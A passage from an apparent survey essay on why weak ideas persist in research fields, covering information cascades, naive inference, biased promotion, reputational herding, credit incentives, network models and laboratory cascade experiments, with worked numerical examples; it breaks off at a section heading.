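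However, more options do not always help. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range and still herd on wrong choices, because only the exact right choice is rewarded. According to the survey, an attractive intermediate option can make things worse if people settle on it too early. A verdict such as "promising but unproven" might play this role in a research field, since people with quite different private views could all accept it.

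Chari and Kehoe also show that Lee's result depends on people acting in a fixed order. If investors can choose when to act, they can wait to learn from others, but they lose returns while they wait. At some point, waiting longer would lose them more than the extra information is worth, so they invest on relatively little evidence. Inefficient herds then reappear, even though investors can invest any amount.

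Very strong private evidence can also break a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, study signals that vary in strength. If there is always some chance of a signal strong enough to outweigh the public belief, however firm, no wrong herd can last forever. Eventually someone gets such a signal and goes against the crowd, and everyone else can infer that this person had strong evidence. If signal strength is limited, a wrong herd may be permanent.

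A herd can be permanently wrong without a cascade in the strict sense. Smith and Sørensen (1996) point out in an earlier draft that cascades might never arise even though herds must. With some kinds of signal, each person could still dissent, but the chance of it shrinks so quickly that dissent eventually stops. An outside observer could not tell this from a wrong cascade.

The published version also considers people with different preferences. They may never agree, because eventually no one can draw a decisive lesson from past choices, and people with the same preferences keep choosing differently. Researchers who disagree about what makes an idea worth adopting could likewise remain divided, no matter how many of them took a position.

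*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* attributes economists' emphasis on signal strength to their focus on models with only two possible states of the world. With three or more states, according to the survey, many natural kinds of signal can't meet the signal-strength condition, and whether people learn the truth also depends on their preferences.

The survey adds that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from nonexistent ones. For a research field, the practical question is how often anyone gets evidence strong enough to overrule the consensus. A mathematician with a counterexample has such evidence, but someone who doubts a long-range forecast usually doesn't.

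### When checking costs something

So far everyone has received a private signal for free. When the survey adds a small fee for each signal to the binary model and keeps copying free, the results get worse.

At p = 0.6, Ann's signal raises her chance of being right from 50% to 60%, so she pays if that gain is worth more to her than the fee. Bob doesn't pay, however small the fee, because no signal would give him a reason to choose differently from Ann. Even if his signal disagreed with her choice, the two signals would cancel out and he could do no better than copy her. Carol knows that Bob only copied, so she also copies without paying. Everyone's choice then depends on Ann's signal alone and is right 60% of the time, compared with 69% when signals are free.

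When evidence takes effort to gather, fine-grained choices and very strong signals no longer guarantee that people learn the truth, because nobody will make that effort once copying is nearly as good. In the models that the survey reviews, learning continues only if there are always some people who can investigate with almost no effort. A field might have such people, such as students who check a classic result as an exercise, but it would need a steady supply of them.

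The group can even do worse than its members would have done alone. Suppose everyone after Ann learns of her conclusion from the same review article, which has a 10% chance of misreporting it. They copy what they read and are right 58% of the time, compared with 60% if each had investigated. Checking would improve each person's chance of being right by only two percentage points, so if it takes more effort than that gain is worth, copying is the reasonable choice.

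This kind of consensus is also fragile. A contrary public signal as precise as Ann's would put everyone back at 50%, and the next researcher would have as much reason to investigate as Ann did. But in this model, nobody after Ann has any reason to look for such a signal. A weak idea could therefore last a long time, even though the field would drop it if evidence against it appeared.

### Counting every choice as evidence

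Everyone in these models knows that their predecessors were copying. When a hundred diners go to the same restaurant, a rational observer infers only two favourable signals. Eyster and Rabin consider people who take each choice at face value and infer a hundred. They attribute this to limited attention. In their account, people see that others' choices reflect their beliefs but overlook that those beliefs came partly from watching someone else.

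This is double counting, and it can cause errors even when people state their exact beliefs. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and five researchers report in turn how likely they think it is to be sound. Taken alone, Ann's reading of the evidence points to 75%, and each of the other four's readings points to 40%.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where 75% is 3 to 1 and 40% is 2 to 3. Ann reports odds of 3. Bob multiplies these by his own ⅔ and reports 2. Carol should multiply only Bob's odds by her own ⅔, because his report already includes Ann's evidence. If she is naive, she treats the two reports as independent and gets 3 × 2 × ⅔ = 4. Dan does the same with three reports and gets 3 × 2 × 4 × ⅔ = 16, and the fifth researcher gets 256.

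| Researcher | Own reading alone | Belief with correct inference | Belief with naive inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bob | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Carol | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| Dan | 40% | 47% | 94% |
| Fifth | 40% | 37% | 99.6% |

Four of the five readings were unfavourable, and together the five make the idea more likely to be unsound than sound. The fifth naive researcher is still almost certain that it is sound, because they have counted Ann's reading eight times: once through her own report, once through Bob's, twice through Carol's and four times through Dan's. In general, the naive person in position t, from the second onwards, counts the first signal 2^(t − 2) times, which gives it half of the total weight.

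Eyster and Rabin simulate a similar setting, in which signals can be arbitrarily strong and everyone's exact belief is visible. Rational people always learn the truth eventually, but naive people become fully confident in the wrong answer about 11% of the time. Rational people who start at 50-50 can be 99% sure of something false at most about 1% of the time, whatever they observe. Rational cascades therefore could not explain a field that was often confident and wrong.

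Naive people can also be worse off, on average, for having seen what others chose. In one of Eyster and Rabin's examples, three people take turns choosing, and each gets a new signal every turn. They may all converge on the wrong answer, even though any one of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two.

Naive inference also removes the fragility of cascades. After a hundred adoptions in the binary model, a rational newcomer needs to see only one contrary public signal, as precise as her own, to go back to following her own signal, whereas a naive newcomer needs to see ninety-nine. The naive newcomer's confidence grows with the length of the herd, so the oldest errors are the hardest to dislodge, and this model comes closer to lock-in than the others discussed here.

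Eyster and Rabin concede that total naivety is an extreme assumption and leads to some wrong predictions. The survey describes a model with milder errors, in which some people act only on their own evidence and the rest have to guess how common such people are. If people slightly underestimate copying, they still eventually learn the truth. If they severely underestimate it, they may become certain of something false, and if they severely overestimate it, their beliefs never settle.

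Real people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully rational. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that rational people should imitate only to a limited degree, because much of a group's behaviour is itself imitation and adds little new information. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin doubt that people are rational enough to discount this repetition fully. The discount is especially hard to work out in research, because it requires knowing who had read whom before making up their mind.

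### The objection that researchers publish their reasons

Researchers publish their arguments and methods, and often their data, so readers can inspect the evidence behind a conclusion. Wrong cascades can't last when people can see each other's signals, so the model might seem barely relevant to research.

Chari and Kehoe address a version of this objection for investors. If investors act in a fixed order and can tell each other their signals, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and no herd forms. Herds can return if investors choose when to act and the project pays slightly more when fewer people have joined it. Researchers also choose when to publish and gain from being early. But the objection is stronger for research than for investment, because readers can check a published argument whatever the author's motives were, while an investor's message only reports a private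 signal.

A better reply is that checking takes effort. The survey finds that wrong cascades can still occur when people can learn the reasoning behind a predecessor's choice with a little effort. In the binary model, this is true however little effort it takes. Suppose Ann and Bob have adopted an idea, Carol has copied them, and Dan's own signal is unfavourable. Dan could read Carol's reasons. At worst, he would discover that her signal was unfavourable too, which would leave two signals on each side. He would then be no better off rejecting the idea than adopting it, so he has no reason to read her paper.

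This result depends on Dan reading only one paper. If a hundred researchers had each published an independent assessment, somebody who read them all could be right about 98% of the time at p = 0.6, compared with 69% in a cascade. Reading them all would often be worth the effort, and whoever did it could publish the result. So if researchers publish their own reasons, a single thorough review could correct a field's mistake.

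But researchers often adopt an argument along with its conclusion. According to the survey, people rarely pass on all the reasons for what they do, especially reasons they got from others. If the hundred papers all repeat the considerations that persuaded Ann and Bob, the thorough reviewer finds only two signals. A less careful reviewer may mistake the repetition for independent support, the naive inference that Eyster and Rabin describe. The doubts that Carol and Dan set aside when they followed the others may never appear in print.

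Citations raise the same problem, because a reader can see that an author cited a source but not whether the author read it. Suppose ten papers cite a claim with approval, but only two of their authors checked it and the other eight trusted those two. At p = 0.6, the two checks justify 69% confidence in the claim, but a reader who assumes that all ten authors checked it will be 98% sure. How often this happens is an empirical question.

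These replies explain how a weak idea could spread through a field that publishes its reasons, but they apply better to some fields than to others. If an argument is short or the data are easy to reanalyse, somebody will probably check it soon after a consensus forms. Outside the binary model, if reading takes very little effort, people may also keep reading until the public belief is fairly reliable, so the cascades that eventually form would usually be right. The replies are stronger when checking takes months or requires skills that few people have.

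They also have trouble explaining how a weak idea could survive a good published refutation. A refutation is a public signal, and a rational cascade should break if the refutation is at least as strong as one person's evidence. In the model, everyone sees public signals without effort, but a real refutation is another long paper that people have to read and assess. People who never read the original argument may not read the reply either, and naive readers may decide that one critic can't outweigh a hundred supporters.

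Specialists who still accept an argument after working through it are not in a cascade. If they are wrong, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation, and the model can't represent one because it assumes that private signals are independent of each other.

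## Models built for science: careers, credit and communication networks

One good piece of contrary public evidence should end a rational information cascade, but weak scientific ideas often survive several. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, cite medical treatments that doctors kept using for decades after published figures counted against them, and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which won few converts for almost a century after 1543. Naive inference could explain some of this persistence. Economists and philosophers of science have also built models in which careers, credit or the flow of results can make a weak idea persist.

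### Promotion by the like-minded

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a shortage of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat show that Friedman could be wrong if senior scientists slightly favour candidates who share their views.

In their model, two paradigms compete. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their adviser's paradigm for life and eventually come up for tenure. A randomly chosen tenured scientist judges each candidate. Followers of the better paradigm produce better research on average, but quality varies randomly, so some of them fail and some of their rivals succeed. A field's *power* is the probability that it would deny tenure to a follower of the worse paradigm if evaluators had no bias. The term comes from statistics, where it means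 the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis. A field has low power if its evidence can't distinguish the two paradigms, or if evaluators ignore evidence that could.

Suppose unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse one, so that power is 50%. Without bias, the better paradigm always wins eventually because its followers multiply faster. With a bias of 20%, evaluators from the better paradigm are a fifth less likely to reject their own side's candidates and a fifth less likely to accept the other side's, so they pass 68% of their own side and 40% of the other. Evaluators from the worse paradigm are a fifth more likely to accept their own side's candidates and a fifth more likely to reject the other side's, so they pass 60% of their own side and 52% of the other.

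If almost all the evaluators follow the worse paradigm, its candidates succeed more often than their rivals, although their research is poorer. The better paradigm takes over the field if more than 22% of tenured scientists follow it, and dies out if fewer do. Akerlof and Michaillat compare this to an experiment with flour beetles at the University of Chicago. The species better suited to the jar did not always win, because beetles eat the eggs of other species more readily than their own.

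So a better theory can still win when power is low, but the outcome depends on how many tenured scientists accept it at the start. The tipping point is never above one half, and it disappears if power exceeds the rejection rate for better-paradigm candidates by at least ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the bias. At a bias of 20%, the required gap is about 17 percentage points, but the gap in the example is only 10.

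Michaillat writes in a summary, also called *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, that even the slightest bias may halt progress. This is true only if the evidence barely distinguishes between the theories. In the example, any bias below about 11% would be harmless.

More power can rescue a better paradigm that is losing. If it has shrunk to 10% of the field, raising power from 50% to 54% is enough to reverse the decline. Akerlof and Michaillat think Galileo's telescopes did this for Copernicus's theory after 1609, because astronomers could not easily reconcile the phases of Venus with the old system. Their example from economics is Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy could have more productive capacity than buyers were able and willing to pay for. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists went on dismissing similar theories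 until the Great Depression made the old view much harder to defend. John Maynard Keynes revived the idea in 1936, but Crocker remained forgotten. Crocker had no students to promote, however, so his case is about why a new idea fails to win its first supporters among established scientists. The model doesn't explain this, because it takes the number of those supporters as given.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that scientists never change their minds. Suppose each tenured scientist brings one candidate up for tenure every two years. Even without bias, the better paradigm in the example would take about 88 years to grow from 10% of the field to 90%. If evaluators stopped promoting followers of the worse paradigm, it would still take about 15 years. The assumption therefore builds considerable persistence into the model even without favouritism. Akerlof and Michaillat defend it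 by citing the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that new paradigms win through new scientists rather than converts. That may be true of some revolutions, but a field whose members change their minds would escape a worse paradigm more easily.

In their model, the worse paradigm can still win even if a committee decides on tenure, or if followers of the better paradigm are more biased or train more students. The same reasoning also applies to hiring, grants and journal reviewing. An earlier version of the paper, *Beetles*, extends the argument to hierarchical organisations, where people with mistaken views can capture the top positions.

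### Being wrong together

Unlike the people in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, who all believe what they say, people in reputational herding may hide what they know. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the standard model, and the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) work through it step by step.

Suppose Ann and then Bob must publicly back or reject an idea, and everyone later learns whether it was sound. Half of all researchers are able, but nobody, including the researchers themselves, knows which. An able researcher's signal about the idea is right 80% of the time, and a less able one's is right 50% of the time. Two able researchers always receive the same signal. Ann and Bob care only about how able they appear.

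Ann rejects the idea, which reveals that her signal was unfavourable. Bob's signal is favourable, so he thinks the idea is 50% likely to be sound. If others inferred Bob's signal from his choice, they would judge him as follows.

| Bob's choice | Chance that he is able, if the idea proves sound | Chance that he is able, if it proves unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the idea alone | 53% | 13% |
| Rejects the idea with Ann | 46% | 65% |

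Bob's average rating would be 33% if he backed the idea and 56% if he rejected it. He therefore rejects it whatever his signal was, and observers who understand this learn nothing from his choice. Disagreement hurts him even before the outcome is known, because two able researchers would have agreed.

This herd is much harder to break than a cascade. Bob would side against Ann only if further evidence made him about 88% sure that the idea was sound, whereas someone who only wanted to be right would need to be just over 50% sure. The pressure to agree is greater if nobody ever finds out who was right. Others would then judge Bob only by whether he agreed with Ann, and would put the chance that he is able at 60% if he did and 33% if he didn't.

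Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required able people's errors to be correlated. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that this is true only in a special case. When signals are independent, observers judge Bob by whether his choice matched the outcome, so he picks the option he thinks is more likely to be right. Suppose everyone initially leans slightly towards an idea and Ann backs it. If Bob's signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers, and the initial lean leads him to back the idea too. He is in the same position as the second diner in Banerjee's restaurant example, although he only wants to look clever.

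That result makes reputational herding more plausible but harder to detect. In the independent case, Bob copies Ann and believes she is probably right, so he would give the same answer in a secret ballot. A secret ballot exposes reputational herding only when reputation leads people to say something they don't believe. In either case, asking Bob what his own evidence suggested would reveal the signal he suppressed, but not why he suppressed it.

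People may also conform because they want approval, whether or not anyone is judging their ability. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill 2005) models people who prefer to side with the majority but have to guess what the majority prefers from how others behave. Most can end up doing something that most of them dislike, even if each has only a mild wish to conform. Neill also distinguishes people who respond to the number of others who have made a choice from people who respond to the proportion. If proportions matter, a visible minority can make others willing to dissent even without new evidence about the idea, so a well-attended workshop of sceptics might change more minds than a refutation would.

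Reputational models are a less natural fit for research than for investment, because researchers also earn credit for being different.

### Credit for being first

Under the *priority rule*, the first person to make a discovery gets all or most of the credit. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that selfish motives such as the desire for credit can serve science better than pure curiosity. Michael Strevens later applied this argument to the priority rule.

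Suppose ten scientists can choose between two ways of finding the structure of a molecule. One has a 60% chance of success and the other 20%, however many people try them. Scientists who only wanted to use the likelier method would all choose the first. But if everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to get the credit, the tenth person to join the first method has a 6% chance of getting it, compared with 20% for working alone on the second. The scientists end up split eight to two, and the chance that somebody finds the structure rises from 60% to 68%, if the methods succeed or fail independently.

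Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, asks when this mechanism fails and a programme attracts far more researchers than it should. One reason is a shared bias. Strevens notes that crowding slows the rush into a favoured programme but can't undo the bias that attracted too many people. In the example, if all ten scientists wrongly put the second method's chance below 6%, nobody will try it. An information cascade could produce this kind of shared mistake. Rewards for originality protect a field against crowding only when some of its members see a neglected idea's promise.

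The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), which surveys simulations of individual scientists following simple rules, describes a 2011 model by Muldoon and Weisberg. In it, scientists who know little about what others are working on, or how likely a project is to succeed, no longer divide themselves well among projects. In a 2021 model by Rubin and Schneider, news of discoveries spreads through a network, so well-connected scientists can get the credit even when someone else made the discovery at the same time. An unknown researcher then has less reason to risk working on a neglected topic. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan found that competition for priority also pushes scientists towards smaller samples. That would make each finding less precise, and so make wrong cascades more likely.

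All this assumes that people can recognise a discovery when someone makes it. If a question may stay open for decades, a researcher who takes the unpopular side suffers for it now and gets little credit during their career, even if they were first to the right answer.

### Reluctance to take risks

Scientists may also bunch together because small steps from known results feel safer. In *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, Weisberg (2013) simulates this on a 101-by-101 grid. Each square is a possible approach to a research topic, and its height represents the importance of what the approach would reveal. The grid has two hills, and the simulated scientists start in the lowlands and see only the results of approaches close to their own.

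In Weisberg's model, "followers" move towards the most important approach that someone nearby has tried, while "mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried. Progress is the share of worthwhile approaches explored. A community of 400 followers explored only 17% of them, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in a fifth of the time. Most of the followers got stuck on approaches of little importance because they kept following each other.

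Followers had to see much more of the grid before they did much better. A group of 150 explored about 10% of the worthwhile approaches when each could see only adjacent squares, and 40% when each could see about an eighth of the grid. A small increase in what they could see made them do worse, presumably because it showed them more of the lowlands and drew them to the same mediocre spots.

Weisberg then let followers sometimes jump further ahead in the direction that looked most promising. Jumping 2% of the time doubled the progress of 200 followers, from 10% to 20%. Raising the rate to 10% and letting followers see more of the grid brought progress only to 24%. The idea came from a programme at the US National Science Foundation, which had set aside $24 million of its $5.5 billion budget for risky proposals. Weisberg concludes that such schemes have a small but significant effect. Doubling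 progress with so little risk-taking seems worthwhile, though it leaves most of the grid unexplored. The programme's share of the budget was also under half a percent, well below the lowest rate of risk-taking Weisberg reports.

There are reasons to doubt these numbers. Weisberg reused the landscape and scientists from a 2009 paper with Muldoon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the 2009 model contained a coding error. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes in the scientists' rules could alter them considerably. The measure of progress also favours mavericks, since a community scores higher the more approaches it tries. A field that needs only the best approach may do well without covering both hills.

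The general point about risk is better supported than the exact percentages. In later models surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia, mixing cautious and adventurous scientists can help, mainly when the problem is hard enough that small improvements lead to dead ends.

The followers in Weisberg's model correctly judge every approach they have tried and use all their private evidence, but they fail because none of them looks far enough from their current approach. Public evidence against that approach would therefore move them only to the next square on the grid.

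### When everyone shares their results

Kevin Zollman's network models, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that a group of scientists can settle on the wrong answer even if they share all their results honestly. This can happen because what scientists believe determines what they study next, and so what evidence the group will have. In basic cascade models, by contrast, wrong cascades can't last if people see each other's evidence.

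Suppose doctors are comparing an established treatment, which works for half of patients, with a new one that, unknown to them, works for 60%. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far and shares the results with colleagues. If the first trial of the new treatment has ten patients, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than five will recover. If every doctor hears of such a result, they may all go back to the old treatment, and nobody will then collect the data that would correct the mistake.

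If the doctors instead form a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, those further away keep testing the new treatment for a while. Zollman called this benefit "transient diversity", meaning that a community explores several theories long enough to avoid dropping the best one, but eventually agrees. Good results also travel slowly, so agreement takes longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that less communication helps in the model only when there are few scientists, each batch of evidence is small and the options differ only slightly. In the example, testing the new treatment on 100 patients instead of ten would reduce the chance of it looking worse than the old one to less than 2%. But if the new treatment worked for only 51% of patients, that chance would be about 38% even with 100 patients.

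This limits the finding but doesn't make it irrelevant. Too much communication can hurt a small field with a hard question and little data, but probably not a large experimental one.

Even in the risky range, reducing communication is only one remedy. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, a fully connected community did better than a sparse one if its members occasionally got information about the option they weren't pursuing. But scientists who decided for themselves how much to explore did too little, because each preferred to let others do it. Frey and Šešelja found in 2020 that a fully connected community also did better if scientists hesitated before abandoning their current theory. A little individual stubbornness may therefore protect a group from an early mistake.

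Less communication can also do harm. Holman and Bruner model a medical community in which one member works for industry and never changes position. The doctors resist that member's influence better when they have more connections with each other. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* (David, 2012) models researchers whose reading of their own results depends partly on the opinions of people they know. Whether the whole community can reach agreement depends heavily on how openly members share what they know. The consensus also depends on the path the community took to reach it, so the community may agree on something false.

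### Choosing a field by its prospects

The models so far mostly concern which answer researchers accept. A field can also go wrong when all its researchers work on one topic. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who must choose between two fields, A and B, and can't switch later. Each field may or may not be viable, and A looks slightly more promising at the start. Researchers' rewards depend on how viable others think their field is, since this affects promotions and salaries. The more people work in a field, the sooner news about it arrives.

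The outcome depends on the kind of news a field produces. In the "bad news" case, research can show that a field is a dead end but can never prove that it is viable. Suppose field A starts with a 60% chance of being viable and field B with 55%. Enough researchers join A that, if it were a dead end, they would have had a 63% chance of finding out by now. If no bad news has come, the probability that A is viable has risen to 80%. Nobody has tested B, so it is still at 55%, and the next researcher has an even stronger reason to choose A. Unless bad news about A arrives early enough, nobody ever explores B.

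Everyone in this story is rational and takes account of the evidence, and A really has passed tests that it might have failed. But the comparison with B is misleading, because B looks less promising only because nobody has worked on it. An observer who saw the whole profession working on A might conclude that researchers had examined B and rejected it.

In the "good news" case, a viable field eventually produces a breakthrough, so the longer a field goes without one, the less likely it is to be viable. With the same numbers, the chance that A is viable would fall from 60% to 36% if no breakthrough came, and B would become the better choice. Researchers may then move into B in a second wave, though some may wait indefinitely instead. Baccara and colleagues give two examples of fields that looked increasingly hopeless before they succeeded. Scientists doubted messenger RNA for decades before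 it led to the Covid-19 vaccines, and Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks long after computer scientists had discredited them.

Career incentives can make this bunching worse. In the bad-news case, rewards for joining a field early and tenure deadlines both speed up the rush into A. A grant for work on B can send everyone to B instead, but it never splits researchers between the two, though well-designed grants can produce a mixture in the good-news case.

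The model assumes that news is conclusive and careers are irreversible, and neither is quite true. In the model, one confirmed piece of bad news destroys confidence in A at once, whereas real researchers can usually explain away a disappointing result. They can also retrain, though often with great difficulty. The model is most useful for topics that gain credibility only because nobody has refuted them. A long-range argument that no available experiment could test would look like such a topic, but its survival would not be evidence for it, and researchers who treated it as evidence would be making a mistake that nobody in the model makes.

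### Telling the mechanisms apart

How a field responds to change can help show which of these mechanisms is at work. A rational cascade and a reputational herd may look identical until somebody publishes strong contrary evidence or dissent stops putting researchers' reputations at risk.

The departure of a leading figure is another useful test. Akerlof and Michaillat cite research on fields in which a star scientist died early. The star's collaborators then published much less, while outsiders, many of them new to the field, published much more and attracted many citations. A cascade does not predict this, because the star's earlier choices remain on record and are as persuasive as before. Favouritism predicts it if the star influenced journals, grants or appointments, and so does competition, since newcomers may have avoided a topic on which the star was likely to publish first.

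None of the models above includes a leader's death or retirement, so the third column of the table extrapolates from them and is less certain than the second. The last column assumes that careers stop depending on agreement, as they might if reviewers and employers no longer knew or cared which side a researcher took. Mechanisms may also operate together. For example, a cascade might establish an idea that biased promotion then protects. The field would then respond to new evidence as the table predicts for biased promotion.

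| Why the field agrees | Strong contrary evidence becomes public | A leader leaves | Careers stop depending on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has seen the same good evidence | Opinion shifts in proportion to the new evidence | No change | No change |
| Rational information cascade | People quickly return to their own judgement, however large the herd | No change, because the leader's choice remains on record | No change, because people already say what they believe |
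| Naive herding | Little change, and less the longer the herd | No change | No change |
| Biased promotion | Established scientists stay put; the field turns over a generation if the evidence affects who gets promoted | Outsiders advance if the leader controlled jobs, grants or journals | The better theory gains ground slowly, as new people replace old ones |
| Reputational herding | Little visible change until the evidence is strong enough to make dissent safe | Doubts surface if the leader's opinion decided reputations | Private doubts quickly become public |
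| Reluctance to take risks | People move to similar approaches nearby | Little change | Some people explore further afield, if they had avoided risk to protect their careers |
| Early abandonment in a close network | People return to the abandoned idea, but the evidence must come from outside the group | Little change, unless the leader connected everyone | No change, because people already pursue what looks best |
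| Bunching in the field with the best prospects | New researchers go elsewhere; specialists remain | Little change, unless the leader's presence made the field look viable | New researchers spread out if a field's reputation no longer affects their rewards |

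## Experiments: urn guesses, song charts and peer reviewers

In a research field, careers, credit and shared evidence can all push people towards agreement, and an observer can't easily tell which is responsible. An experimenter can remove most of these pressures. If students are paid only for guessing correctly, they gain nothing from agreement itself, so those who set aside their own evidence and copy others probably do so because they think the others are right.

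### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) recreated the binary model with urns and balls. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A were of one kind, and two-thirds of those in urn B were of the other kind. The experimenters chose an urn by rolling a die out of the players' sight. Six students then took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing a guess about the urn. After the last guess, the experimenters revealed the urn, paid everyone who had guessed correctly and started a new round.

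Each ball is a private signal that is correct with probability p = 2/3. If the first two players both guess A, a third player who draws a ball favouring B should still guess A, as Carol did in the binary model. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made one possible. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues recounted the cascades in 45 of these six-person rounds in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the rounds, and at least one formed and then broke in 27%.

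A run of matching guesses proves little, because players whose balls agreed with the crowd would have made the same guess alone. But among players in a cascade whose own ball contradicted the crowd's guess, a little under three-quarters still followed the crowd. This is the clearest evidence that the mechanism exists, and the experimenters could get it only because they knew what everyone had drawn.

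Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first players happened to draw the rarer kind of ball. If players follow their own draw when the evidence is tied, the model predicts that one cascade in five will be wrong at this signal precision.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and again observed substantial cascades. They also tried a payment rule that rewarded people for agreeing with one another, to imitate settings in which people have a reason to make their reports match. The original design had no such incentive, so this version is closer to reputational herding.

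### Paying for a signal

Players in the original experiment got their ball for free. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small fee for it. In theory, only the first player should pay, as in the earlier example with Ann and Bob, but players paid far more often than that.

Kübler and Weizsäcker explain the result by how many steps of reasoning people carry out. To see that buying a signal is pointless, the third player must work out that the second player had no reason to buy one and so was only copying the first. The fourth player needs a longer chain of reasoning. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated that people reason only a few steps, and that their inferences become much noisier with each extra step.

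This has two opposite implications for research. If people like to check for themselves even when copying would earn them more, a field should contain more independent evidence than the theory predicts. But people who can't follow a long chain of copying will struggle to notice that a popular claim rests on one person's work, which is the error behind naive inference. The experiment is better evidence for the second implication, since a small fee is not very comparable to the months it can take to check a scientific argument.

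### Longer queues

With only six players, a cascade has little time to break. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at two Californian universities in 2002 and 2003, with two levels of signal precision. They paid a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. They ran one extra session with more precise signals.

| Precision of each signal | People in the sequence | Number of sequences | Sequences with a cascade that never broke | Average number of cascades per sequence |
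|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 3/4 | 20 | 30 | 28 | not reported |

According to the 1992 model, nearly every sequence should have had exactly one cascade, which lasted to the end. In the four main treatments, that happened in only 25 of 322 sequences. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again.

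In 84% of cascade breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted the crowd. Later players seem to have understood that a break usually reflected contrary evidence, because about three-quarters of them then guessed in line with their own signals. A single dissenter could therefore reopen a question the group had apparently settled.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their expected payoff more. People who go against a cascade lose less, on average, if their own signal also contradicts it, so dissent carries information about that signal. Joining the crowd does too, because each person who joins could have dissented. The public belief therefore keeps growing after two matching choices instead of stopping there, and in the long run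 it reaches the truth.

The title *Self-correcting Information Cascades* slightly overstates the findings. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, and otherwise the group returned to the same mistake. Correct cascades were much more stable, and fewer than 6% of those that broke were followed by a wrong one. Repeated breaks therefore moved groups towards the truth, but slowly. At 21% per break, a group would need about three breaks for an even chance of escaping its error.

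Goeree and colleagues also report that the longer a cascade had lasted, the less likely it was to collapse. This contradicts the simple theory but fits their own model, in which each additional follower adds a little evidence. It would also fit naive inference, in which people believe each follower adds evidence even when it doesn't.

### How much weight people give their own signal

People in these experiments often follow their own signal when they would do better to copy others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) measures this tendency using pooled data from 13 experiments. A player who wanted to be right as often as possible would abandon their own signal once the odds that it was wrong rose above 1:1. The average player did so only when the odds were above 2:1. When copying was the better choice, players failed to copy more than half the time.

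In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias of the same kind. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable the signals were, although the experimenters had told players the true figures in advance. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those figures, with a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. In their analysis, the average player switched once their own signal was about 61% likely to be wrong, or odds of roughly 3:2. Players copied others in 60% of the cases where copying was better, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

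These mistakes cost players fairly little. When they should have copied, they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid, presumably because many of their errors were in close cases.

These thresholds largely explain the table above. The first person whose signal disagrees with a cascade should, like Carol, think the crowd is right with probability p. When the precision is 5/9, the odds are 5:4, which is below either estimate of the average threshold, so cascades should break constantly. At 2/3 the odds are 2:1, close enough to the threshold that some people follow the crowd and others don't. At 3/4 they are 3:1, and most people should be willing to copy. This fits the jump from 12 unbroken cascades in 90 sequences to 28 in 30, although the last figure comes from a single session.

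In the binary model, 39% of cascades are wrong when the precision is 5/9, but only 10% when it is 3/4. So cascades in the laboratory were least stable at the low precision that makes wrong cascades most common in the model. A field whose members each have weak evidence may be prone to wrong cascades, but if its members behaved like these students, its prevailing view would also keep changing.

This makes a permanent wrong cascade a less likely explanation for a weak idea that has lasted for decades. Like the overconfident researchers described earlier, players who trust themselves too much inform everyone who guesses after them, and they lose little by doing so. Some may do this on purpose, since a player who knows others are watching has a reason to reveal an unusual signal.

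However, every player in these experiments had drawn a ball themselves and knew exactly how reliable that private signal was. A researcher who cites a paper without reading it has no private signal to overweight. The laboratory evidence therefore counts mainly against cascades among people who have examined an argument and formed a view, and much less against cascades among people who defer to others.

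### When copying helps

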